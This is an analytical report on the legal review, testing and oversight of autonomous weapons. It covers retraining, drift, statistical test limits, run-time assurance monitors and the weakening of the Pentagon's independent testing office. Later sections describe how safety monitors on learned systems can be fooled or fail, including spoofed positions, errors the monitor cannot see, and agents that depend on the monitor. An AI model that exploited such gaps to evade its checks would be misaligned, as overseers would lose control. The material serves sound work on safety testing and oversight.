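In the matrix, the reviewer accepted a result of 0 wrong attacks in 400 and rejected a result of 22 in 200. No treaty states an acceptable error rate, so the reviewer could not base either decision on one.

The closest thing to a standard is a person's "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful. Sanders and Copeland note that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required this in the Galić case, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo. The munition has a confidence score instead of a belief, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean it is right nine times in ten. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough.

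Lawyers also cannot convert "reasonable" into a single percentage, because it depends on the situation. A crew with two seconds to react to an incoming missile may reasonably act on weaker evidence than a planner with several hours. The duty to take precautions also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong object once in 100 times when it acts alone, and once in 1,000 when a soldier checks its pictures. If the radio works and there is time to check, launching it in autonomous mode may be unlawful, even with an error rate of 1%. If jamming makes checking impossible and the only other option is unguided artillery, autonomous mode may be the most careful choice available.

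The same false-positive rate leads to more mistaken attacks where there are more tractors, so a lawyer can't approve a rate without knowing where the army will use the munition.

Each state therefore has to choose its own standard. Sanders and Copeland suggest that a state might, for ethical and policy reasons, hold a machine to a stricter standard than reasonable belief. That would be sensible for a weapon that repeats its mistakes across a whole fleet. Because states can choose different standards, one ally could approve the munition for farmland in spring while another prohibits it, without either misreading the law.

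The law sets no figure for reliability, but a reviewer can still record one. The desert entry is based on 400 trials without a failure, which support a failure rate below about 0.75% at 95% confidence if the trials were independent. If the reviewer records that figure as the basis for the approval, later results can show that the approval was wrong, which almost no evidence could do if the review only called the munition "sufficiently reliable".

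### Whether anyone can test proportionality

Critics of autonomous weapons often make the stronger claim that one of the rules cannot be tested at all. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told a British meeting reported by UNA-UK, which campaigns in support of the United Nations, that machines lack the human judgement needed to apply proportionality, distinction and precaution. The argument is most persuasive for proportionality, which requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, because the two have no common unit. Experienced officers can disagree about whether destroying a command post justifies a risk to three people in the house next door, so testers would have no agreed answers to mark a machine against.

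Testers can check parts of the proportionality calculation. A program can count the people near a tank and estimate how many the blast would injure, and testers can compare its estimates with the real numbers. They have no similar benchmark for whether the expected harm is "excessive". Comparing the machine's answers with those of officers would only measure agreement, and the officers would disagree with each other on the cases that matter most.

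The usual reply is that the commander makes the judgment before launch, so the machine doesn't have to. The commander also sets limits to keep that judgment valid until the attack. Boothby and Schmitt have both defended versions of this argument. If a commander sends the munition over an empty plain for thirty minutes to attack only tanks, they can estimate in advance what each attack would gain and whom it might hurt.

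Limiting the area keeps the munition over ground that the commander has studied. Limiting the target type keeps the military advantage roughly constant, because destroying one tank is about as useful as destroying another, whereas "any military vehicle" could be anything from a missile launcher to a water truck.

The time limit matters because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose a surveillance drone shows that a farm is empty, and that families return to it at random, on average once every five hours. After *t* hours, the chance that someone has come back is 1 − e^(−*t*/5), which is about 10% after thirty minutes and 70% after six hours. A commander might reasonably accept a 10% chance when attacking a tank beside the barn, but after six hours someone would probably have returned, and the drone footage would still show an empty farm.

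The reply is sound for the munition as described. Testers can check whether the munition stays within its square and time limit and attacks only targets on its list. They can also check whether officers' forecasts of civilian presence stay accurate for half an hour. The reviewer can then reject uses in which no commander could make a sound forecast.

This argument becomes less convincing as the limits on the weapon loosen. Using a weapon that patrols a province for three days would require judging attacks that nobody can foresee. Even on a short mission, an attack can lose its military advantage, for instance if the crew has abandoned the tank or a ceasefire has begun. A commander who has lost contact with the munition can't call off an attack that has become excessive. The critics are right that nobody can certify a machine's ability to judge proportionality, but this rules out only weapons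 that would need that ability.

### How four countries conduct reviews

In the United States, each military department reviews its own weapons, usually through its senior uniformed lawyers. The questions in the *Law of War Manual* are narrow, but Directive 3000.09 partly compensates by requiring the same weapon to pass policy checks on human judgment and risk to non-targets. But those checks can be waived, and the rewritten directive may change them.

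Britain is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its reviews. In its 2016 description of the process, which Buchan quotes, the ministry promises a further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". Moving the munition from desert to farmland would apparently count as a change in use, even if the munition itself had not been modified. British reviewers also consider how the law is likely to develop, which makes sense for a weapon that may stay in service for 30 years.

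Australia has gone furthest in public towards the wide view. Its April 2024 guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their life, from inception to service, though Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Australia has also convened three meetings at which states compared methods. The first, in Sydney in 2023, produced a list of 30 elements of possible good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), by Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, records that experts from eight states attended the second. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national practices that government experts presented at the third, in Geneva in March 2025.

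The Netherlands reviews weapons through a standing committee that advises the defence minister. A committee can bring lawyers, engineers and officers together from the start, whereas a lone lawyer has to know whom to ask. But the committee still depends on the programme for evidence.

All four countries seem to take reviews more seriously than most, but outsiders can't compare how strict the reviews are because they are nearly always secret.

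### What the UN talks have produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Liivoja writes for the Lieber Institute that some of the states keenest on a ban were at first suspicious of legal reviews because opponents of new rules kept presenting reviews as the alternative. New rules and reviews are compatible, because if a treaty banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, someone would still have to check whether each weapon was predictable.

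In 2019 the parties endorsed a principle that closely follows Article 36 but ties the duty to each state's existing obligations. Under a more specific conclusion adopted in 2023, reviewers must ask whether a weapon is "capable of being used" lawfully, and should also consider its technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets. The quoted phrase sounds like the narrow view, but a lawyer who did all of this for the munition would have done much of a wide review.

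The talks then produced a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the group of governmental experts that worked on it. As of December 2025 it stated that countries "should":

- review the legality of new autonomous weapons, and of changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects
- test the weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use in operational environments
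- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
- take measures against unintended bias and automation bias

The third item is similar to the reply about proportionality, but it also caps the number of attacks. The cap is useful because a commander who has judged one attack acceptable has not necessarily judged 40 attacks acceptable.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that a few participants wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations instead of recommendations. Stop Killer Robots urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations". This concern is reasonable because a simulation can easily omit details such as the presence of harvesters.

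By the last evening of the final session, in September 2026, the paragraph on legal reviews had apparently changed from "should" to "must". The change may not add much. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it understood "must" to reflect only the obligations that each state already had, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. The chair also recorded an understanding of "specific group of targets" that closely matches the American one, so the munition would count as autonomous under the UN text too.

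The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair told a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text required control and human judgment, and that it required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. ICRC (2026) had called for negotiations in 2027 and for the text to include the limits on targets it recommended in 2021. Those limits would still allow a munition that attacked only tanks.

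The review conference in November did not agree to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. The proposal for a protocol was first changed to one for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and Russia then refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". States decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

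Lawyers reviewing the munition in December 2026 therefore apply the same binding law as a year earlier. They can still use the September report as a checklist, and a reviewer who ignored its items on testing would have to explain why, at least to allies. States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto that treaty, but they could refuse to join it.

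### Placing legal advisers inside defence firms

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) observes that Article 36 reviews typically happen late in the acquisition process. By then the developers have chosen the sensors and trained the model, and the programme has probably spent most of its money, so the review often comes too late to influence the design.

In September 2026, Wood and Hamilton proposed that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where they would give advice at the company's discretion. Review would then run alongside development instead of beginning when the weapon is ready. The proposal is meant to help with testing and the senior review as well as the legal review. Wood and Hamilton argue that a late review leaves officials lagging behind the technology, and that any defect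 they find forces the firm to redo every version already built on top of it.

In the case of the munition, an adviser who joined in the third month might ask whether the camera can show people standing beside a tank, while changing the lens would still be cheap. If a reviewer first asked in the thirtieth month, the firm would have to replace the lens, collect new pictures, retrain the recogniser and repeat the flight trials. To avoid that expense, officials might well settle for a line in the handbook about avoiding populated areas. The adviser could also get the firm to record the evidence that reviewers will need, such as results for each season, while it is still easy to collect.

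The weakness is that firms consult the advisers only "at a company's discretion". Firms that already care about the law will use them most, and a firm that suspects its recogniser is bad at spotting ambulances may prefer not to ask. Making the advice compulsory would solve this, but it would also turn the advisers into inspectors, and engineers might stop speaking freely in front of them. It might be better to keep the conversations confidential and require the firm by contract to hand over all its test results, good and bad.

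A second difficulty is that the adviser will come to share the firm's view of its product. Hardly anyone could assess a munition's safeguards impartially after spending two years helping to design them. Someone else should therefore conduct the formal review and give no weight to the adviser's earlier approval. Otherwise, firms will treat friendly remarks made early in the project as a promise.

The savings may also be smaller than Wood and Hamilton hope. They expect advisers to speed up reviews without adding overhead, but lawyers who understand machine learning are scarce, and a military that sends them to contractors will have fewer to do its own reviews. Advisers can't shorten the flight trials either. Wood and Hamilton concede that bureaucratic reform can't remove the difficulty of testing learned systems quickly.

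An American adviser's work would also not establish the munition's legality for foreign buyers. Article 36 covers acquisition, so Britain or Australia would have to review the munition against their own treaties before buying it. They could save time by using the firm's test evidence if the contract let the firm share it.

The proposal is still worth trying, because early advice costs little compared with retraining a model and most of its risks are manageable. A trial could place advisers with a few firms and compare those firms' programmes with similar ones that had no adviser. The useful measures would be how many legal problems the final reviewers found, how late they found them, and how much redesign followed. A shorter review would be weak evidence of success by itself, since a reviewer who trusted the adviser too much would also finish sooner.

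## Retesting and re-approving a weapon that changes after fielding

An approval covers a munition as it was when testers, lawyers and officials examined it. A year later, the army may have retrained the munition's target-recognition software 26 times and moved the munition from desert to farmland, and the enemy may have changed how its tanks look. Somebody then has to decide which test results still hold and which approvals have lapsed.

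### What triggers new work

The 2023 Department of Defense directive, still the latest published text, responds to several kinds of change:

| What changes | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Anything in the weapon, after initial operational testing | Tests that critical safety features still work, automated where feasible |
| An operating state | Extra tests of how the weapon behaves in that state, as DOT&E directs |
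| The ways the weapon can move between states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole weapon |
| The surroundings | Monitoring, to find out when more testing is needed |
| Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures, if they "substantially differ" | Both rounds of senior review again |
| Any modification the service intends to make | A legal review |

An operating state describes the weapon's status, such as "searching", "diving" or "ditching". If engineers added a state in which the munition lands on a roof and waits, testers would have to test the munition in that state. Retraining the recogniser changes which objects make the munition go from searching to diving, but adds no new state. That change may matter far more, so a rule that requires testing new states fits hand-written software better than learned software.

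The general rule on changes covers retraining, but its stated aim is only to protect "critical safety features". If a programme lists only the stop command, the area limit and the fuze as critical, a retrained recogniser could pass without anyone measuring how often it mistakes tractors for targets. The recogniser should be listed too, because the directive also calls for "sufficient confidence" that a changed weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements.

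The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires test plans to explain how often developers retrain a model and which regression tests follow. A regression test repeats an earlier test to catch anything that used to work and no longer does. Programme managers must set the criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding. Testers must support ways to return to an earlier version or a "safer mode" if a model does not work as it should.

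An army can restore an older version of a weapon's software in minutes if it has kept a copy. But the old version may miss tanks that the enemy has since repainted, and soldiers would need the handbook that describes that version's weaknesses.

The June 2026 White House memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor could not quietly send out a new recogniser, for example, although the memorandum does not define "materially".

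### When a retrained model is "substantially" different

Suppose developers retrain the recogniser on 5,000 new photographs without changing its code, target list or mission. The old version got 980 of 1,000 test photographs right, and the new one gets 982. The new version could have corrected 16 old errors and made 14 new ones, and all 14 could involve the same make of grain lorry. Sijie Yan and colleagues call these new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), a study of how to update image classifiers without causing them.

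Whether retraining calls for a new senior review depends partly on what "algorithm" means, which the Department of Defense directive does not define. The glossary of the department's manual describes an algorithm as a process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, any amount of retraining would produce new models without changing the algorithm. But the directive tells testers to confirm that "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which seems to imply that new data does change the algorithm. Programme managers who are short of time will prefer the manual's definition because it could spare them a new review.

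Measuring how much the network's weights have changed doesn't reliably show how much its behavior has changed either. Retraining may alter nearly every weight slightly and barely affect the outputs, or alter a few weights and create a new blind spot. The manual also warns that separate training runs on the same data can produce different models, so even retraining without new data gives testers a model they have not tested.

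Defining "substantially" by the weapon's behaviour would be more useful. The directive allows this, because a change needs a new review only if it takes the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved", and the officials can write that scope. They could approve the munition only if its false-positive rate stays below a given figure for each common type of civilian vehicle. The false positives on grain lorries would then trigger a review even though the average score had improved.

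Small changes can also add up, so that the last of 26 fortnightly versions in a year differs greatly from the first even though each differs little from the one before. The directive's baseline for a variant is the weapon that officials approved, so a programme should measure changes from that version, not the previous one. Reviewing every version would be impractical, since two rounds of review for each would make 52 reviews a year for one munition.

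The rule on new senior reviews is weakest when a weapon's surroundings change but the weapon does not. It covers modified versions and variants, and a munition approved for use in a desert and then shipped unchanged to a country of small farms is arguably neither. Commanders must still use weapons consistently with their testing and approval, which should stop them from launching the munition there, but only if someone has told them what the approval covered.

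### When lawyers have to look again

The directive requires a legal review of an intended "modification", without the qualifier "substantially", so on its face the rule could cover every retraining. Other standards are narrower. Britain promises a further review after a change in "use or capability", Buchan would require one after a material change, and the UN experts' draft referred to changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects.

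Whether a retrained recogniser meets these standards depends on which errors it makes, so lawyers need test results to tell whether they must start a review. The original reviewer can make this easier by listing the findings that support the approval, such as no wrong attacks in 400 desert trials. A new version would reopen the review if its test results no longer supported one of those findings. New evidence about the old version should also reopen it, because an approval based on a wrong error rate is unsound even if nobody has modified the weapon.

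### Noticing drift

Drift is the loss of performance as real conditions move away from the training data. For example, the recogniser might have learned to associate welded cages with tanks because enemy crews fit them to protect against drones. If civilian lorry drivers start welding cages onto their cabs for the same reason, the munition becomes more dangerous to them even though its software has not changed.

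An army can look for drift in the pictures the weapon takes in or in its results. A program that compares incoming pictures with the training data can flag a change on the first day of snow, before anyone knows whether the recogniser does worse in snow. The same program may not flag lorries with cages, because both lorries and cages appear in the training data.

Checking results is more reliable but much slower. Suppose the share of wrong strikes doubles from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, analysts would need to confirm what was hit in about 800 attacks. At 20 a day, this would take 40 days. Those attacks would include about 16 wrong strikes instead of the expected 8, and developers who retrain the munition every fortnight would have done so at least twice by then. Analysts who pool results from several versions may also blame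 the wrong version.

Some programmes may not monitor their systems at all after deployment. NPR reported that in the GAO survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three officials said they did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has arranged for the weapon to send back data.

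### A 30-day test of a 14-day model

Developers finish a version of the recogniser every 14 days. The army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the munition fails less than 0.1% of the time, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure. A test range that can run 100 trials a day needs 30 days to run them.

Testing of version 1 begins on day 0. Version 2 is ready on day 14 and version 3 on day 28, so when testers clear version 1 on day 30, it is two versions out of date. If they insist on testing every version in order, the queue keeps growing. They clear version 12 on day 360, but developers finished it on day 154, and by then 14 newer versions are waiting.

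Skipping versions works better, with testers taking only the newest one whenever the range becomes free. Soldiers then receive a model that is at least a month old, and it may be about two and a half months old by the time its replacement arrives. To clear every version within 14 days, the army would need to run 214 trials a day. If each trial used up a $50,000 munition, the munitions would cost about $3.9 billion a year.

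Frequent testing also makes a pass less reliable. A munition that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a programme submits 26 versions with that failure rate in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. Testers therefore need to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

The directive makes this problem harder because, for safety, it also requires engineers to be able to quickly correct unintended behaviour, such as a munition attacking grain lorries. But the correction needs testing too, and during those 30 days the army still has the version that attacks lorries. It can keep using that version, withdraw it, or forbid its use wherever there are grain lorries. Such a restriction will often be the best temporary answer because it takes effect at once, provided the order is precise.

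In 1991, a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, from engaging a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system's clock lost accuracy the longer it ran, so the radar looked for incoming missiles in slightly the wrong place. Restarting the system would have reset the clock. GAO found in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the Army had released corrected software on 16 February and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without explaining how long that was. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to engage the Scud on 25 February, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

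Hasty updates can cause widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was a data file, which the company checked less thoroughly than program code and did not release in stages. A military that treats retraining as "only new data" would be making a similar assumption that changes to data need less testing than changes to code.

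The rewrite of the directive could favour speed over testing. In a January speech that NPR quoted, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June, Gallego asked him how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing.

### How much old evidence carries over

Testers could save time by giving partial weight to the previous version's trials when they evaluate a new one. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, describe research for DOT&E on weapons "built to change over time". The team developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, simulation and operational tests. Combining results across versions is a similar problem, and one common method, the power prior, counts each old trial as a fraction of a new one.

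The range can run 1,400 trials in 14 days. To support "below 0.1%", the old version's 2,995 trials would have to count as another 1,595, or about 0.53 of a new trial each. If each should count as only 0.2, the total would be 1,999 and would support only "below 0.15%". Without any credit for the old trials, 1,400 clean new trials support "below 0.21%". The fraction is a judgment about how alike the two versions are, and it can't be estimated from the results if both versions passed every trial.

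Comparing the two versions directly gives firmer grounds for credit. Whenever the new version fails, either the old one would have failed too, or the old one was right and the new one is wrong. Therefore:

New failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new errors

where a new error is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Testers might replay 100,000 recorded approaches through both versions and find that their choices differ in 300. Analysts only have to examine those 300, not all 100,000. If they find 20 new errors, the rate is 0.02%, or at most about 0.03% after allowing for chance. Added to the old version's limit of 0.1%, this puts the new version below about 0.13%, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. The manual includes this technique, differential testing, among its examples of test methods.

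The calculation is valid only if the recordings represent the conditions in which the army will use the new version, and the old limit of 0.1% applies there too. The rest of the weapon must also work as before, which would not be true if the new model took 0.5 seconds to process a picture instead of 0.3. The recordings don't change with the munition's movements, so if the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, they don't show what it would have seen next.

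The assumption about conditions is the hardest to defend, because armies often retrain a model when conditions have changed. If the enemy has adopted a new camouflage, the army urgently needs the update, but the old 0.1% applies to conditions that no longer exist and is weak evidence of how the recogniser will perform now.

After an update, earlier tests of the warhead, the fins and the radio should still apply as long as the new model does not make the munition fly differently. Tests of the operators may no longer apply. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make people working with it perform worse. The people had learned when to trust the old version, and the new one made errors in cases they no longer checked. For example, soldiers who know that a munition confuses harvesters with tanks may avoid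 using it over farmland in August. If an updated version confused grain lorries with tanks instead, they would need to learn that.

### What each remedy gives up

Several remedies reduce the amount of retesting, but each gives up something:

| Remedy | What it avoids | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Retesting after retraining | Keeping up with the enemy |
| Ban learning in use | Changes that nobody has tested | Adaptation while out of contact |
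| Approve a range of changes in advance | Repeated senior reviews | Officials' scrutiny of each version |
| Automate regression tests | Many live trials | Protection from problems missing from the stored tests |
| Run the new version without weapon authority | Risk from the new version during the trial | Time, and a way to send data back |
| Add a verified monitor | Proving fixed limits again for each version | Protection from errors the monitor can't measure |

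**Freezing** the model suits a weapon whose targets rarely change. A turret that shoots at missiles over the sea might keep the same model for years. If a munition that hunts tanks is frozen, its test results still apply to the model but become less relevant as tanks change. The army still has to monitor this drift, and may eventually have to retire the weapon even though it still works as tested.

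A ban on learning in use barely limits the munition, which flies for half an hour and then explodes or ditches, so it has almost no time to benefit from what it learns. Without a ban, a thousand munitions could become a thousand different models, and testing one would provide little information about the others. A ban would be more limiting for an underwater vehicle that spends two months out of contact. The directive doesn't explicitly ban learning in use, but its requirement to test changes is hard to reconcile with a weapon that changes itself in combat. The Department of Defense manual does allow for systems that change their behaviour in response to incoming data, and requires testers to characterise the behaviour that emerges.

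**Advance approval** has a precedent in medicine. Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. In 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that keeps to the plan does not need a new application for each update.

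Officials could do the same for the munition. They might allow retraining on new photographs of vehicles already on the target list, as long as the camera and network design stay the same and the error rate for each type of civilian vehicle stays below its limit. A new type of target, or use in a town, would need another review. The directive's wording seems to permit this already, because a weapon within the scope of an earlier approval needs no new one. But officials could define that scope so broadly that no change falls outside it. They would also rely on tests chosen before anyone knew what errors later versions would make.

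Automated regression tests are the remedy that takes the least work, and the manual requires testers to automate as much as possible. A computer can rerun every stored test overnight, including one for each past mistake. A version that attacks grain lorries would fail only if the collection contained pictures of grain lorries, so the collection, like the independent test set, needs new pictures regularly.

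Engineers can expose a new software version to real roads, civilians and enemies without giving it control of the weapon. The old version flies the munition while the new one analyses the same images and records what it would have attacked. If the munition's computer can't run both, engineers can run the new version afterwards on video sent back from the flight. An army that flies 200 missions a day would have 2,800 missions on which to compare the versions after two weeks. Somebody still has to work out which version was right whenever they disagree, and the old version keeps making its own mistakes during the trial.

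The army could then issue the new version to one battalion before the rest. This limits the number of wrong strikes if the version is faulty, but people living near that battalion bear most of the risk. A staged release should therefore come after the other tests and not replace them.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance can enforce fixed limits as well as check for unfamiliar pictures. A small, simple program monitors a few quantities, such as position, height and time since launch. If the learned part is about to break a limit, the monitor takes over and takes an action that engineers have already shown to be safe. Engineers write the monitor by hand and can examine it line by line, or prove mathematically that it enforces the limits under stated conditions. Retraining the recogniser does not change the monitor, so most of the evidence for it carries over to the next version.

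The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, uses the same idea to protect human pilots. It continually predicts the path of a last-moment recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft will soon be unable to clear the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including one who had passed out. The system works whatever the reason for the dive, so the same approach could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

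Darren Cofer and colleagues applied run-time assurance to a neural network in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). The network steered a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line, while separate monitors checked whether it was operating safely. In the demonstration, the monitors and a safe fallback kept the aircraft within its limits even when the network was defective. Like the tests of the X-62A's safety filter, this result is encouraging for enforcing limits on movement, but a few demonstrations cannot show that the failure rate is low.

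None of them shows that a simple monitor can recognise a wrong target. In an invented example, the munition flies 10,000 missions, leaves its square in 30 of them and dives at the wrong object in 10. A monitor that prevents 99% of the excursions would reduce them from 30 to fewer than one. If the next retraining raised the wrong dives from 10 to 40, the monitor would not react, because the tractors are inside the square and the munition attacks them within its time limit. To catch those mistakes, the monitor would need its own learned model to recognise tractors.

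The monitor can also fail if its information is wrong. An enemy who fakes satellite-navigation signals could make the munition appear to be inside its square when it is over a town, so engineers need an independent way to check its position. They also need to test the fallback with each new version, because a retrained model might fly the munition into a steeper dive than the fallback can recover from.

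Training with the monitor switched on can also make an agent depend on it. In a 2022 ablation study of run-time assurance and reinforcement learning, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues found that some agents became dependent and behaved less safely without the monitor. Testers should therefore test the learned part both with and without the monitor, and count how often the monitor intervenes. If interventions rise from one flight in 1,000 to one in 50 after an update, the weapon may still keep within its limits, but something has gone wrong with the model.

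### Updating in a war

Enemies can adapt faster than any of these tests can be completed. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that one type of precision artillery shell was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it, but 6% effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The jamming affected the shell's guidance, not a learned recogniser, and this may be an extreme case. But even if engineers had produced a correction on the first day of the decline, a 30-day test would have taken up most of those six weeks.

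Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and can be updated quickly, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). They have plenty of recent video to use. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of it from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. Developers also have a strong incentive to keep updating, because autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, according to Bondar.

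The pilot seems to be the check that best survives frequent software updates. In the common Ukrainian arrangement, the pilot chooses the target on a video screen and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. If an update is bad, the drone will usually miss the chosen vehicle. The pilot often sees the failure on video and can report it to the developer the same day. Ukraine publishes little about how it tests individual updates, but a month-long test would be hard to fit between updates.

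Feedback of this kind is good for finding drones that miss, but much worse for finding ones that attack the wrong thing, particularly if nobody chose the target. A pilot knows which vehicle the drone was supposed to hit, whereas the soldier who launched the loitering munition knows only that it was supposed to hit a tank. If the munition loses contact and hits a tractor, the army may never find out. Ukraine's experience therefore supports fast updates more strongly for software that guides a drone to a chosen target than for software that chooses the target.

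American forces could not just copy the practice of finding faults in combat, because testing and legal review must come before fielding, even under a waiver for urgent need. The army could prepare for a faster cycle before a war by agreeing which changes need no new review, building the stored tests and fitting the monitor. It could also decide in advance to let the munition's steering software change every two weeks but require a full test before any change to the software that picks its targets.

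## Who does the checking, and how independent and well resourced they are

Retesting a weapon every few weeks takes many engineers and analysts, who must be free to report that it failed. In the United States, much of that freedom comes from a 1983 law that created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official who has no part in buying weapons.

### Why buyers don't mark their own tests

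A programme manager is supposed to deliver a weapon on time and within budget. If the loitering munition fails its operational test, the manager may face a year's delay and lose funding, so the manager has an incentive to make the test easy. The manager could do this without being dishonest, for example by scheduling the trials for May, when there are no harvesters in the fields, or by counting a wrong dive as a success because the operator stopped it in time.

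In a letter to Hegseth published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress trace the creation of DOT&E to scandals over poor testing, citing the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Sergeant York had something in common with today's autonomous weapons, since it used radar and a computer to find and track aircraft. The Army began buying it before it had done well in realistic trials. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after such trials in 1985. By then the programme had cost about $1.8 billion.

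The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) mostly oversees tests that others run. Each service has its own operational test agency, which is separate from its purchasing offices but still answers to its leaders. An Army tester can therefore contradict a munition's programme manager fairly safely, but may find it harder to contradict a general who has promised it to the troops. DOT&E is outside the services and reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, but it is not independent of the secretary, who can cut its staff.

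The law also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in a major weapon's operational test, except in jobs they would do in combat. The test should show how soldiers would manage in a war without, for example, a company engineer to restart the munition's computer before every flight.

### What DOT&E can stop

The director must approve the test plan, including its funding, in writing before operational testing of a major programme can begin. The director can refuse if, for example, the plan has no trials over farmland. The law also requires the director to report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat before the programme moves to full-rate production.

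The director can't veto production or fielding. If the report shows that the munition dived at a tractor on one flight in fifty, the Army can still buy 10,000 of the munitions. But Congress would know about the failures and could withhold the money.

Much of DOT&E's influence therefore depends on people reading its reports. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website, according to Senator Warren's office. These reports were the main public record of how individual weapons had performed in operational tests, and the natural place to look for official findings on AI and autonomy. Outsiders now have to rely on old copies, audits and leaks.

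### Which weapons fall outside its list

The oversight list of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, covers major programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost, and any others the director adds. Cost is a poor guide to how much harm a weapon could do to civilians. An army that bought 10,000 munitions at $50,000 each would spend $500 million, well below the billions in procurement that usually make a programme major, but those munitions could strike 10,000 objects.

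Many new weapons also go through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route to build a prototype or field a fairly mature design within about five years. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of these programmes, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on DOT&E's list. GAO identified concerns that the services might be using this and other rapid routes to avoid operational testing requirements. In its covering letter to Congress, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes.

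The list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in 2025. Expensive programmes can drop off it too. An earlier letter from Senator Warren's office gives the example of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, meant to replace or add to part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still requires testing and a legal review for an autonomous weapon that is not on the list. But no outside official has to approve the test plan, and Congress may hear about the results only from the people who want the weapon.

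### Staff and money since 2025

Hegseth ordered DOT&E's reorganisation in May 2025. Reported figures for the staff cut vary, partly because some cover authorised posts and others cover only filled posts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| People in post, or allowed | 94, of whom 82 were civilians | 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader |
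| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |

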